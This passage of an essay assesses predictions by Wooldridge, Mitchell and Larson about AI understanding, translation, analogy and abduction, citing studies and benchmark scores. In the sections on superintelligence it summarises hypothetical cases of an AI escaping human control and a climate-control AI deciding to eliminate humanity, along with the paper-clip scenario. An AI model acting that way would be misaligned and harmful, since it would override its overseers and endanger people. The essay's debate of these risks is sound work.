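Wooldridge also argued that a person's understanding of the photograph is grounded in experience. A fan might remember a favourite episode, or being frightened by the monsters as a child, while CaptionBot had no body and no experiences. He argued that understanding involves more than turning a certain input into a certain output, but added that CaptionBot's lack of experience did not prove that AI systems cannot understand. No caption, however good, could refute his claim about what understanding involves, so performance cannot settle this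 part of the argument.

### The opening of Proust

The second product was Google Translate. In 2019 Wooldridge gave it the first paragraph of Marcel Proust's *À la recherche du temps perdu*, in which the narrator falls asleep over a book, wakes half an hour later and feels that he has become the book's subject. Wooldridge acknowledged that the test was unreasonably difficult. The result was recognisable but comical. In the translation, the narrator wants to "ask the volume" he thinks he is holding, when Proust's narrator wants to put it down. He also wants to "blow my light" rather than blow it out, and feels that he is "what spoke the book" rather than what the book was about.

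Wooldridge argued that a translator of Proust needs to know much more than French, including that people of the period used candles, that François I and Charles V were rivals, how French writers of the time wrote, and what concerned Proust. He thought a neural network like the one in Google Translate had none of this knowledge.

The argument is reasonable, but the example supports it poorly. Google Translate rendered the rivalry between the two kings correctly without any knowledge of history. Its worst mistakes were in ordinary French. *Poser* can mean to put something down or to ask a question, and the words "in my hands" later in the same clause show which meaning Proust intended. The text also mentions the candle one sentence before the light that the narrator wants to blow out. A system could avoid both errors by using the surrounding words better, even without any knowledge of Proust.

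Google Translate had probably also learned from the professional translation that Wooldridge printed beside its output, C. K. Scott Moncrieff's of 1922. An 18-word clause about the thought that wakes the narrator is identical in both, including the rather formal "would awaken me". Moncrieff's text is now widely available online, so a fair repeat of the experiment would need an equally difficult French novel that nobody has translated.

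Background knowledge matters more for decisions that depend on the whole work. Proust's novel begins with the word *Longtemps* ("for a long time") and ends, thousands of pages later, with *le Temps* ("Time"). A translator who knows this may try to preserve the echo, but couldn't learn of it from the first paragraph alone.

### Where professional translators do better

In *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023), Karpinska and Iyyer had GPT-3.5 translate paragraphs from novels in 18 language pairs, then hired translators to mark the errors and choose between versions. The model made fewer mistranslations and grammatical errors when it translated a whole paragraph than when it worked sentence by sentence. That result supports the simpler explanation of Google's trouble with *poser*. But GPT-3.5 still made serious mistakes and sometimes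 left things out, and Karpinska and Iyyer concluded that a human translator was needed to preserve the author's voice.

Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, compared published human translations with the output of nine translation systems, including language models. The published translations were consistently better, and the models translated more literally and with less variety. The result depended heavily on how people judged the texts, and counting errors missed much of what makes a literary translation good. When students marked individual errors, they rated nearly 60% of the human translations as no better than the machine ones. When judges picked the best and worst of several versions, they identified the human translation 80–100% of the time.

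These studies tested models that are now at least two generations old, and there appears to be no comparable study of the leading models of late 2026. Machine translation between major languages has largely stopped making the errors that Wooldridge found funny. Professional translators had a clear lead in style and voice in 2024, but it is uncertain how much of that lead remains.

### Were there breakthroughs "at least as dramatic as deep learning"?

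Wooldridge concluded from the two examples that deep learning would be part of the solution, but that a proper solution would need much more than "a larger neural net, or more processing power", or more French novels to train on. It would need "breakthroughs at least as dramatic as deep learning itself". He suspected that these would combine deep learning with explicitly represented knowledge, facts that people or programs write down in a form a computer can reason with. This resembles the hybrid AI that Marcus and Davis wanted.

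Wooldridge knew that earlier attempts to build AI on explicit knowledge had gone badly. The best known was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 to record everyday human knowledge in one vast system. Curtis recounts that its knowledge was patchy and its answers were unpredictable. Researchers joked that bogusness was measured in micro-Lenats, because nothing could be as bogus as a whole Lenat. Wooldridge therefore wanted a way to connect the two approaches, which nobody had yet found.

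One candidate for the breakthrough is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Its central operation, attention, lets each word draw on other words in the text. The network computes three lists of numbers for every word, called a query, a key and a value. To interpret word *i*, it compares that word's query with the key of each word *j* and calculates a weight:

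*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the weights for each word add up to 1. The network then averages the values of all the words *j* using these weights. In Proust's sentence, *poser* could give large weights to *volume* and *mains* ("hands"), which would favour "put down" over "ask". The network repeats this operation many times, in many layers.

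In September 2021, Fortune's *A.I. keeps on trucking despite threats of a long and cold winter* credited transformers with better machine understanding of language and better translation. But Google researchers had published the design in 2017, and had developed it for translation, so it cannot be a breakthrough that was still missing in 2020. It is also a type of deep learning and contains no written-down facts.

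The second candidate is scale, which Wooldridge had said would not be enough. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 and nearly the same design. About 93% of its training text was English, and nobody trained it specifically to translate. Yet its developers reported that, after seeing a few examples, it scored higher on a French-to-English test than the best specially trained system they could find, though they suspected stronger ones existed. The test counted overlaps with a reference translation, so it is a poor measure of literary quality. Still, the result shows that a much larger network trained on general text had picked up translation as a by-product. Shadbolt, in *From So Simple a Beginning*, also describes the growth in computing power and data as crucial to the success of modern machine learning.

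The third candidate is the later training on human rankings and checkable problems, which made models far more useful. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought has the best claim to being a new idea since the book, but GPT-4 could answer questions about stories and pictures before that method arrived in 2024. Training on human rankings came earlier, but it mostly taught models to use what they had learned from text.

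Whether all this was "as dramatic as deep learning" depends on what counts as dramatic. Training one enormous model on general text could fairly be called a breakthrough, because in 2019 most systems learned a single task from examples of that task. But this makes the prediction correct only by counting scale as the breakthrough, and Wooldridge had specifically said that a larger network and more data would fall short. His suspicion about explicit knowledge was wrong for ordinary translation and for describing photographs. A language model stores its knowledge of candles and kings in its weights and needs no database to translate a sentence about them. The claim remains open for translation at the level of Proust, because no model has been shown to match the best translators.

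### Grades

"Far from solved" was a fair description of the hardest tasks in early 2020. It also implied that they would not be solved soon, and the grades below apply to that forecast.

| Task | Evidence and date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a story and answering questions about it | GPT-4 answered questions about very short stories in March 2023. Models can probably now do the same for a novel, less reliably. | Failed for short stories |
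| Interpreting what is happening in a picture | A model came within about three points of people on questions about film scenes in July 2023. Clocks and calendars still caused trouble in about 2025. | Failed for everyday scenes |
| Communicating with a person and understanding | ChatGPT held fluent conversations from November 2022. | Failed for conversation; not decidable for understanding |
| Producing genuine art | Models write poems and stories, but people disagree about what would make them genuine art. | Not decidable by performance |
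| Translating great literature | Published human translations were still better in 2024. | Held so far |
| Human-level general intelligence | In late 2026 the leading models still did less well at work that calls for judgment, and no system had shown a full range of physical skills. | Held so far |

The last grade follows Wooldridge's own standard. Wooldridge wrote in *From the Golden Age to... Roombas* that full AI would do everything a person can, including reading a book, writing one, understanding a joke, making an omelette and tying shoelaces. Language models have made great progress on reading, writing and understanding jokes, but very little on making omelettes or tying shoelaces.

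The order of the ranking has held up less well than its final entry. Wooldridge ranked driverless cars as an easier problem than reading stories, with impressive progress already made. By 2026, driverless taxis carried passengers in several American cities, but no car could drive itself everywhere a person can. Programs that discuss stories and photographs, meanwhile, were available to anyone with a phone. One reason may be that a chatbot can make an occasional mistake without hurting anyone, so companies could release it much earlier. Another may be that the internet contained a huge amount of text to learn from and nothing comparable for driving.

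Wooldridge was more accurate about speech translation, which he expected to become easy. He predicted in the introduction that high-quality translation would be possible in real time within a decade. In 2025, about five years before that decade was up, Google added live speech translation to its video calls and Apple added it to its earphones.

### Wooldridge's later views and the verdict on danger

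In *What Is Missing from Contemporary AI? The World* (2022), Wooldridge acknowledged that models like GPT-3 were impressive at producing language, but argued that having no body and no contact with the world limited what they had learned and could do. This develops the book's remark that CaptionBot was disembodied, and it implies that text alone can give a machine only part of common sense. Later models have succeeded on questions about stories and film scenes, which shows that this part is larger than the book suggested. Cooking and tying shoelaces are better tests of the common sense that text can't provide.

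He has changed his mind less about the singularity, the idea that machines will become as intelligent as people, improve themselves and escape human control. In *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge* (Bi, 2025), he called this story "deeply implausible" and complained that it distracted from real risks. He thought it appealed to people partly because even a small chance of an enormous disaster seems worth worrying about, and partly because the story of a creation that turns on its maker is as old as *Frankenstein*. He thought the debate had become "slightly hysterical" after ChatGPT's release.

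The book concluded that AI would not cause such a catastrophe soon, if ever. Its section on the subject is called "The Singularity is Bullshit" (Krzanowski, 2021). Wooldridge argued that predictions of a singularity relied on faster hardware, although the real limit on AI was software, which improves much more slowly; a blog review, *Michael Wooldridge* (2021), highlights this argument. He also argued that success at Go or video games had brought machines nowhere near general intelligence, and that nobody understood how the human mind produces it. The book's web page adds that fears of a robot takeover distract people from more immediate harms such as algorithmic bias and fake news. Wooldridge did see other dangers in AI. He discussed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance at length, and warned that a machine might carry out an instruction in a way its owner never intended, as in the well-known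 thought experiment about an AI told to make paper clips.

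## Mitchell, Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans (2019): machines lack meaning and analogy

Wooldridge put understanding a story near the hard end of his ranking. A few months earlier, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had explained why she thought machines were so far from it. She argued that AI systems process words and pictures without grasping what they mean, whereas people cope with new situations largely by analogy, seeing what a new case has in common with one they already know.

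Mitchell called the obstacle "the barrier of meaning", a phrase she took from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. In a 2018 newspaper essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, she wrote that AI systems "sorely lack the essence of human intelligence", by which she meant the ability to understand the situations we experience. She was also certain that the latest forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fall short, as earlier ones had.

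### The burned hamburger

Mitchell opens the book's chapters on language with a story set in a restaurant. A man orders a rare hamburger, and it arrives burned to a crisp. When the waitress asks whether it is okay, he says, "Oh, it's just great," and storms out without paying. She shouts after him about the bill, then mutters, "Why is he so bent out of shape?" After the story, Mitchell asks whether the man ate the hamburger, according to SuperSummary's study guide *Artificial Intelligence*.

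Most readers are sure that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story leaves this out. They know that a burned hamburger is the opposite of a rare one, so "just great" must be sarcastic. They also know that people storm out when they are angry, and that a customer who refuses to pay usually thinks he got nothing worth paying for. Mitchell used the question as a standard for question-answering systems, and thought that no system of the time had the connected concepts needed to meet it reliably.

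The example is older than her book. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle described a man who storms out over a burned hamburger, and asked the same question about him. Searle was discussing programs that used hand-written scripts to answer questions about restaurants, and argued that a program could give the right answers without understanding anything. Language models have almost certainly been trained on that passage or discussions of it, so a correct answer about the hamburger is now poor evidence of common sense.

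Mitchell had Google Translate turn the story into several languages, then asked colleagues who spoke them to translate the results back into English. The story's meaning was lost, according to a reader's review on LibraryThing's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Mitchell recalled in a December 2019 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 33*, that the restaurant bill became a piece of legislation in French. The program missed a clue in the same sentence as "bill", the word "waitress".

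The reviewer on LibraryThing later asked ChatGPT 3.5 to translate the story into Swedish. It translated "bill" correctly and rendered "bent out of shape", which has no Swedish equivalent, as the word for "upset". The reviewer also tried the joke that ends the book, where Mitchell invites any computer reading the book to say what "it" refers to in the previous sentence. ChatGPT first explained the joke without answering. When asked again, it correctly said that "it" referred to the field of AI. One person's trial of one model proves little, but the result is consistent with research on literary translation, in which language models made fewer mistakes when they could use a whole paragraph.

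### Why a "human-level" reading score meant little

In January 2018, the year before Mitchell's book was published, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly passed the average human score on a reading comprehension test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Headlines announced that machines could read as well as people. SQuAD pairs passages from Wikipedia with questions, and each answer is a phrase that appears in the passage. Suppose a passage includes the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work." A program can pick out "1932" as the answer to "When did the bridge open?" without knowing what a bridge is, if it has learned that "when" calls for a date and that the right date is usually close to the verb.

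According to SuperSummary, Mitchell discounted the SQuAD result because the test never required a program to infer what a text left unstated. The hamburger question could not appear in SQuAD because no phrase in the story answers it. She also pointed out that programs did much worse on harder science questions from the Allen Institute for AI.

Mitchell was right about SQuAD, as the reading model that failed on Almanzo's wallet illustrates. Her criticism applies less to later language models, which write their own answers and can reply "no" to a question that the text leaves open.

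### Performance and meaning

Mitchell's book claims that machines could not yet do certain things with language, and that they did not understand language even when they performed well. Her favourite example of performance exceeding understanding was speech recognition. Software could transcribe speech very accurately, but nobody supposed that it knew what the speakers were talking about.

A month after the book came out, Mitchell applied both claims to GPT-2 in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019). She tried a reduced version, which produced the statement that boiling water "turns into iced water". She wrote that people use mental models to understand a sentence, whereas GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever". For example, if we read that Susan went to the doctor and got a flu shot, we know that the needle hurt, that somebody else probably held it, and that Susan does not live at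 the doctor's office.

At the end of the essay, Mitchell considered the possibility, contrary to her deepest intuitions, that a program could converse fluently without understanding, and that engineers needed only to add more layers to the network and train it on more and better data. "I would bet against this," she wrote. Three years later, ChatGPT was holding open-ended conversations. Its developers had not relied only on more layers and data, since they also trained it on human rankings, but it was the same kind of network as GPT-2.

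In *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), Mitchell made the claim about meaning more precise. She argued that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that "a machine exposed only to language cannot gain such an understanding". Language models had by then nearly matched people on several tests of common sense, but she attributed much of their performance to statistical shortcuts, often with good evidence.

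The bet and the 2021 claim are now hard to defend together. If today's models converse well without understanding, Mitchell has lost the bet. If they converse well because they understand, then networks that learned mainly from text have acquired something she thought text could not give them. Both cases assume that the models converse well, which Mitchell does not deny. Reviewing a book about language models in 2025 for the TLS, the London literary weekly, she called their human-level ability to generate language "indisputable". She also accepted that they had captured something of the semantics of language by learning which words occur together. Her example was "bill", which means one thing near "beak" and another near "plumber". Google Translate had trouble with the same word in 2019.

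Test results have settled the claim about performance against Mitchell for short stories and ordinary conversation. They can settle her claim about meaning only so far as "meaning" implies something testable. On The Jim Rutt Show, she explained understanding with a story about a child who runs a race barefoot and wins. Anyone who understands the story can say that the child wanted to win, that his feet probably hurt and that he wasn't wearing socks. By that standard, a model that answers such questions about many new stories understands them to a considerable degree. But Mitchell also holds that understanding may depend on having a body, a self and something to care about, and a reading test can't show whether a program has those.

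As a compromise, she proposed in the Quanta Magazine column testing machines on "infant metaphysics", the grasp of space, time and objects that babies seem to have before they can speak. That would at least make part of the argument testable.

### Letter strings in two alphabets

Mitchell has done much more experimental work on analogy than on stories. As a doctoral student of Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, she wrote Copycat, a program that solved analogies between strings of letters. Hofstadter had devised these puzzles as a simple setting for studying how people apply an idea from one situation in another. Solving them requires little knowledge beyond the alphabet.

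*Artificial Intelligence*, Warne's (2020) review of Mitchell's book, gives one of Mitchell's examples: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to?

1. Only the last letter of *abc* has changed, from *c* to *d*.
2. The solver needs a description of the change that also fits other strings, such as "replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet".
3. The last letter of *pqrs* is *s*, and the next letter is *t*, so the answer is *pqrt*.

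"Replace the last letter with *d*" describes the first change equally well and gives *pqrd*, but most people find that answer too literal. If the target is *iijjkk*, most people treat each pair as a single unit and answer *iijjll*. Mitchell calls this kind of shift, here from single letters to pairs, a conceptual slippage.

The same puzzle works in an alphabet nobody has seen before. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, illustrate their test with one that runs *m, q, a, t, z*. If *mqa* changes to *mqt*, the last letter has again been replaced with the next one, because *t* follows *a* in this alphabet. The same change turns *qat* into *qaz*, because *z* follows *t*. Someone who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will answer *qau*.

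Invented alphabets became important because of a dispute about GPT-3. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave the model letter-string analogy problems in the ordinary alphabet, and on most types of problem it beat the average score of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3. But the model had seen the ordinary alphabet many times in training and might have relied on that familiarity.

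Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two explanations. They made 28 alphabets by shuffling 2, 5, 10 or 20 of the letters, and made others from symbols that are not letters. They recruited 263 people online, gave each 14 problems, and gave similar problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the alphabet printed in the question. To check that the models could follow a shuffled alphabet, they also asked which letter came next in one, and the models usually answered correctly.

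On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about as well in strange alphabets as in the familiar one, but the models did worse, especially with symbols. The gap between people and models shrank on harder problems, which could involve doubled letters, reversed order or distracting extra letters. With three such complications, people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 got 19.5%.

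Lewis and Mitchell found the same fragility in number puzzles, in which the solver fills the gap in a grid of digits. GPT-4 solved 81.0% when the gap was in the usual place at the bottom right, but only 47.7% when the researchers placed it at random. People's scores rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4 or to people. When GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a third, it was right 16 times out of 18 if the correct story came first, but only 11 times out of 18 if it came second.

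Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that shuffled alphabets test more than analogy, because a solver also has to count positions in an unfamiliar list. According to Long and colleagues, a model that could write and run code to do the counting performed better on these problems. Counting is a separate skill, so a model might see the analogy and then miscount. But people solved the problems without a computer, so Lewis and Mitchell were still right that the models were less robust than people.

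Newer models have made this argument largely obsolete. In November 2026, Long and colleagues published a study that tested five models on 1,200 problems each, all in a shuffled alphabet. Half the problems used neighbouring letters, and the other half used every second letter, as when *ikmo* becomes *ikmq* in the ordinary alphabet.

| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
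| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |
| People, in an earlier study by Webb and colleagues | Not given | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4, which was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, got 89.33% right with neighbouring letters even at its low reasoning setting. Lewis and Mitchell had not tested reasoning models or written-out chains of thought. Their results were therefore accurate for the models of 2022 and 2023 but gave no reason to expect the weakness to last.

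These scores have limits. Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet, and the problems follow a published benchmark that developers could have trained on. The human figure comes from different participants under different conditions. The weaker models' scores also varied widely by problem type. Qwen3.8-27B solved nearly two-thirds of the problems with every second letter, but only 3% of those that involved repairing a faulty sequence.

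It is harder to say what success with letter-string problems shows about analogy in general. Copycat solved many of them decades ago, and nobody thought it could do anything else. GPT-5.4 is more impressive because nobody designed it to solve them. But Mitchell said on The Jim Rutt Show that she cared about letters only as a stand-in for everyday analogies. Someone who has learned what walking a dog looks like, for example, will recognise it when the walker has ten dogs or is riding a bicycle. She thought machines would need this ability to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar situations.

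In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In 2023 Mitchell and two colleagues made an easier set, ConceptARC, with groups of puzzles about a single idea such as "inside" or "above". A solver who has grasped the idea should be able to solve the whole group. People solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 about a third. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on hidden ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing. Mitchell and colleagues later found that o3 could match people on ConceptARC when it received the grids as text, but that its rules relied on accidental features of the grids more often than people's did.

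The book's view that machines cannot make humanlike analogies was accurate for letter strings in 2019 but no longer is. For analogy in general, it is now partly wrong. Models can transfer rules to new material in several kinds of puzzle, but their good answers sometimes rest on rules that a person would not have chosen.

### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's recent criticism concerns this unevenness. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she accepts that AI has won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing scientific problems. But she argues that an AI's success at one task is little evidence of success at the next. A teacher who has seen a person do advanced mathematics can safely assume that the person can also do sums, but this kind of inference often fails with AI.

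Her main example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of five kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A solver who treats the detail as an instruction to subtract gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

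Apple's researchers first released that work in October 2024, so the models it covers are at least two years old. The Yale Review essay cites no newer test of such problems, so it gives no evidence that the leading models of 2026 still fail them. The kiwi problem itself is now too well known to test whether they do.

The broader description of models as uneven still fits. Examples include their trouble with clocks, GPT-5's mixed results on software tasks of similar length and, more recently, Qwen's 3% on faulty sequences. But unevenness is a matter of degree, and people are uneven too. In Lewis and Mitchell's experiment, human accuracy fell from 75.4% to 35.8% when the researchers added a single complication. Models are peculiar in that their failures are hard for a person to foresee.

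Mitchell made a related argument about self-driving cars in 2019. Any particular unusual event is rare, but unusual events as a whole are common, and a car without common sense may not know what to do about a snowman in the road or a traffic light that stays red for five minutes. She predicted on The Jim Rutt Show that companies would avoid this problem by limiting driverless cars to well-mapped areas and suitable weather, and that is close to what had happened by 2026.

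In the Yale Review essay, Mitchell also explains why she distrusts benchmarks. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A network that classified photographs of skin as cancerous or harmless had partly learned to look for rulers, which doctors often place beside a suspicious patch. People who write examinations for humans assume that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet. In an August 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she argued that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition.

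Mitchell's position has changed more than its tone suggests. In 2019 she wrote that GPT-2 had no world models at all. In 2026 she wrote that whatever world models AI systems may have, if any, "are not like ours". The two statements are consistent, because GPT-2 was a far weaker system. But the newer one leaves open the possibility that a machine has learned a good deal about the world from text, which she had ruled out in her 2021 column.

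### Why Mitchell did not fear superintelligence

Mitchell's book came out within weeks of Russell's *Human Compatible*, and she answered Russell in a 2019 newspaper essay, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, partly adapted from the book. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thought the example was inconsistent, because the machine is supposed to surpass people even in general wisdom and social skills, yet it lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted this.

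1. Human intelligence is a strongly integrated system. Emotions, desires and a sense of self and autonomy cannot easily be separated from the rest of it.
2. General intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment.
3. A generally intelligent machine would not have a goal that somebody had simply inserted. Its goals would develop along with its other qualities, because it would be embedded in human society and culture.
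4. Its common sense, values and social judgment would therefore temper the way it pursued those goals.

It follows that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would not carry out an instruction so literally that it killed people. Mitchell was tentative about this view. She wrote that superintelligence without human limitations "may be a myth", and said of her belief that general intelligence cannot be isolated from human shortcomings, "I can't prove it." People sometimes summarise her as saying that such a machine is incoherent, which is a stronger claim than she made. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and critics reply that a machine could understand human values without sharing them.

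Mitchell supported the argument with a passage from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in which Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He thought perhaps not. Our neurons perform elaborate calculations, but we cannot use them to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking program might have no better access to its own circuits. Early language models fitted this well. GPT-3 ran on chips that did trillions of calculations a second but still made mistakes with small sums. Later models, however, can pass a sum to a calculator program and get the answer almost at once, so a machine can combine flexible language with a computer's speed and precision. This weakens Mitchell's suggestion that general intelligence would come with human limitations, but it does not affect the premise about values.

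Mitchell also wrote that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". The reader on LibraryThing recalls that this was one of the book's reasons for not worrying about machines whose values differ from ours. Seven years later, no system has the full range of human abilities, so the forecast has held so far, but most of the period it covers is still to come. Mitchell also sided with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who had bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a machine tries to convince judges that it is human through conversation alone. The bet is still open, but Kapor looks much less likely to win than he did in 2019.

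Mitchell saw more danger in machines that people trust too much. When she prompted the reduced GPT-2 with the statement that vaccines cause autism, its output added that they also cause brain damage and linked to two real scientific papers on other subjects as support. She called the passage "terrifying" in her 2019 essay on GPT-2.

Mitchell has hardly changed her mind about superintelligence. In the TLS she described the usual scenarios as speculative and "science fiction-like". In The Yale Review she linked the fear of AI going "rogue" to a habit of picturing these systems as individual minds. She argued that if people thought of AI as a cultural technology, like the printing press or the library, they might regulate it more like medical devices and cars.

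## Larson, The Myth of Artificial Intelligence (2021): computers cannot infer explanations

Mitchell thought that machines lacked concepts and analogies, while Erik Larson thought that they lacked abduction. Abduction, the central idea of his book, means inferring a plausible explanation for something observed, and he thought that no amount of data could give machines this ability. Larson is a computer scientist who founded two AI companies with support from DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to Horgan (2023), in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*, he worked in the early 2000s on Cyc, the store of hand-written facts that Wooldridge discussed. Harvard University Press published Larson's book in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3 appeared.

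### Three inferences about a wet street

Larson took the idea from Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who divided reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. In the 2023 talk that Horgan describes, Larson illustrated abduction with a wet street, an example that can also illustrate deduction and induction.

| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
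| Deduction | Rain always wets this street. It rained last night. | The street got wet last night. | Nothing, if both starting statements are true |
| Induction | It rained on 30 nights, and the street was wet after each one. | Rain always wets this street. | A 31st night that breaks the pattern |
| Abduction | The street is wet. Rain always wets this street. | It probably rained. | Another cause |

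The abductive conclusion doesn't follow logically, because other things can wet a street. Larson suggested a water tanker that dumped its load, children with water guns, and a car that ran over a fire hydrant. Most people would still guess rain, because they know that it rains often and that tankers rarely spill.

Probability theory can handle this comparison. Under Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* given the evidence *e* is proportional to the product of two numbers:

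*P*(*h* | *e*) ∝ *P*(*e* | *h*) × *P*(*h*)

*P*(*h*) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered, and *P*(*e* | *h*) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose it rains on one day in five, a tanker spills on this street on one day in 10,000, and either event would certainly wet the street. Rain is then 2,000 times as probable as a spill. But if the neighbouring streets are dry, and rain misses them on only one rainy day in 100,000, the spill becomes 50 times as probable as rain.

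Bayes's rule can only compare explanations that somebody has already thought of, so it can't come up with the tanker. Larson was mainly interested in the earlier step of thinking of an explanation, in which people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities", as The Next Web (2021) quotes him. A good guess also suggests how to test it. Corfield, in *deduction, induction, abduction*, extends an example of Peirce's in which somebody finds white beans near a bag of white beans and guesses that they came from it. If all the beans in the bag are also large, the next step is to check whether the loose ones are.

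One of Larson's examples is Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun when the data did not yet favour the idea. Another is Dupin, the detective in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", who considers a razor, tufts of hair, untouched valuables and a voice in a language no witness can identify, and infers that the killer was an orangutan. Following Peirce, Larson held that people also make such guesses all the time without noticing, when they follow a conversation or recognise an azalea.

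### The argument

Larson's argument has four steps.

1. Understanding language requires abduction, as does intelligence in general. Larson called abduction "inference that sits at the center of all intelligence", according to The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*
2. Machine learning "is only induction", as Larson put it in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*.
3. Abduction does not reduce to induction, to deduction or to a mixture of the two. The book's final chapter, *The End of Science?*, calls induction "provably distinct from abduction" and concludes that there is no bridge between them.
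4. Machine learning therefore cannot produce understanding, and general intelligence will require a fundamental discovery.

Larson concluded that "deep learning is a dead end", but he did not claim that machines could never think. He considered human-level AI a scientific unknown and accepted that somebody might discover how to program abduction. Some of his admirers went further. Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021), an article about the book, asserts that some of the necessary thought processes "are just not computations, period".

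A review from the Independent Institute reduces the book to a simpler argument: human-level intelligence requires abduction, nobody knows how to program abduction, and so computers do not have human-level intelligence. This version describes only the state of computers at the time, and it was true in 2021. The reviewer also objects that researchers do not agree on how people use abduction, or even on what the word means. This is a serious problem for Larson because a vague definition makes it hard to show that a machine lacks the ability.

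Larson gave two technical reasons why he thought machine learning was too limited. The first, which he called the empirical constraint, was that a program can learn only from features it can extract from the data automatically. For example, a program that looks for company names may process a sentence saying that a firm "decided to name the operating system 'Blue Box'". A reader can tell from the context that Blue Box is a product here, but Larson thought the program could not use this clue. The second was the frequency assumption, that common features are more useful for learning than rare ones. Sarcasm is rarer than literal speech, so a program might advertise sunscreen in response to "Get me some sunscreen!" posted during a blizzard.

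Both reasons fit older language software, for which engineers chose the features by hand. A transformer learns its own features and can use every other word in the sentence, including "operating system". It also trains on so much text that something that makes up a tiny share of it can still occur millions of times. Larson added that models were "saturating", meaning that more data no longer improved them much. But GPT-3's developers had already found steady gains with size in 2020, which suggested otherwise.

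### Is machine learning only induction?

Larson's argument depends on the premise that machine learning is only induction. This is a defensible description of training, because a trained network generalises from a huge number of examples. But the premise must also hold for what the network does after training, and that doesn't follow from how it was trained. A child may learn long division from worked examples, which is induction, and then apply the procedure to new numbers, which is deduction.

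Text contains many explanations, so a network that learns to predict text has to predict how explanations end. Just before Dupin names the killer, a program that can work out the answer from clues such as the hair and the voice will predict the next words better than one that can't. Training favours whatever improves the predictions, and that could include something that works like abduction. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, because a proof that induction and abduction are different kinds of inference can't settle the question.

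Some philosophers accept Larson's premise but not his conclusion. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that language models do rely on induction, of a kind that identifies which differences in circumstances affect the outcome. If Pietsch is right, Larson described the method correctly but greatly underestimated what it could achieve.

### The rise and fall of the Winograd schema

Larson's main evidence that machines could not understand language came from Winograd schemas. These go back to a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". "They" refers to the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second.

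In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed replacing the Turing test with a set of many such pairs. Each schema has one right answer, whereas a machine in a Turing test has to deceive judges, for instance about having a body, and the judges may disagree about whether it has succeeded. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is an insiders' history of the test. Its five authors include Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, and Gary Marcus.

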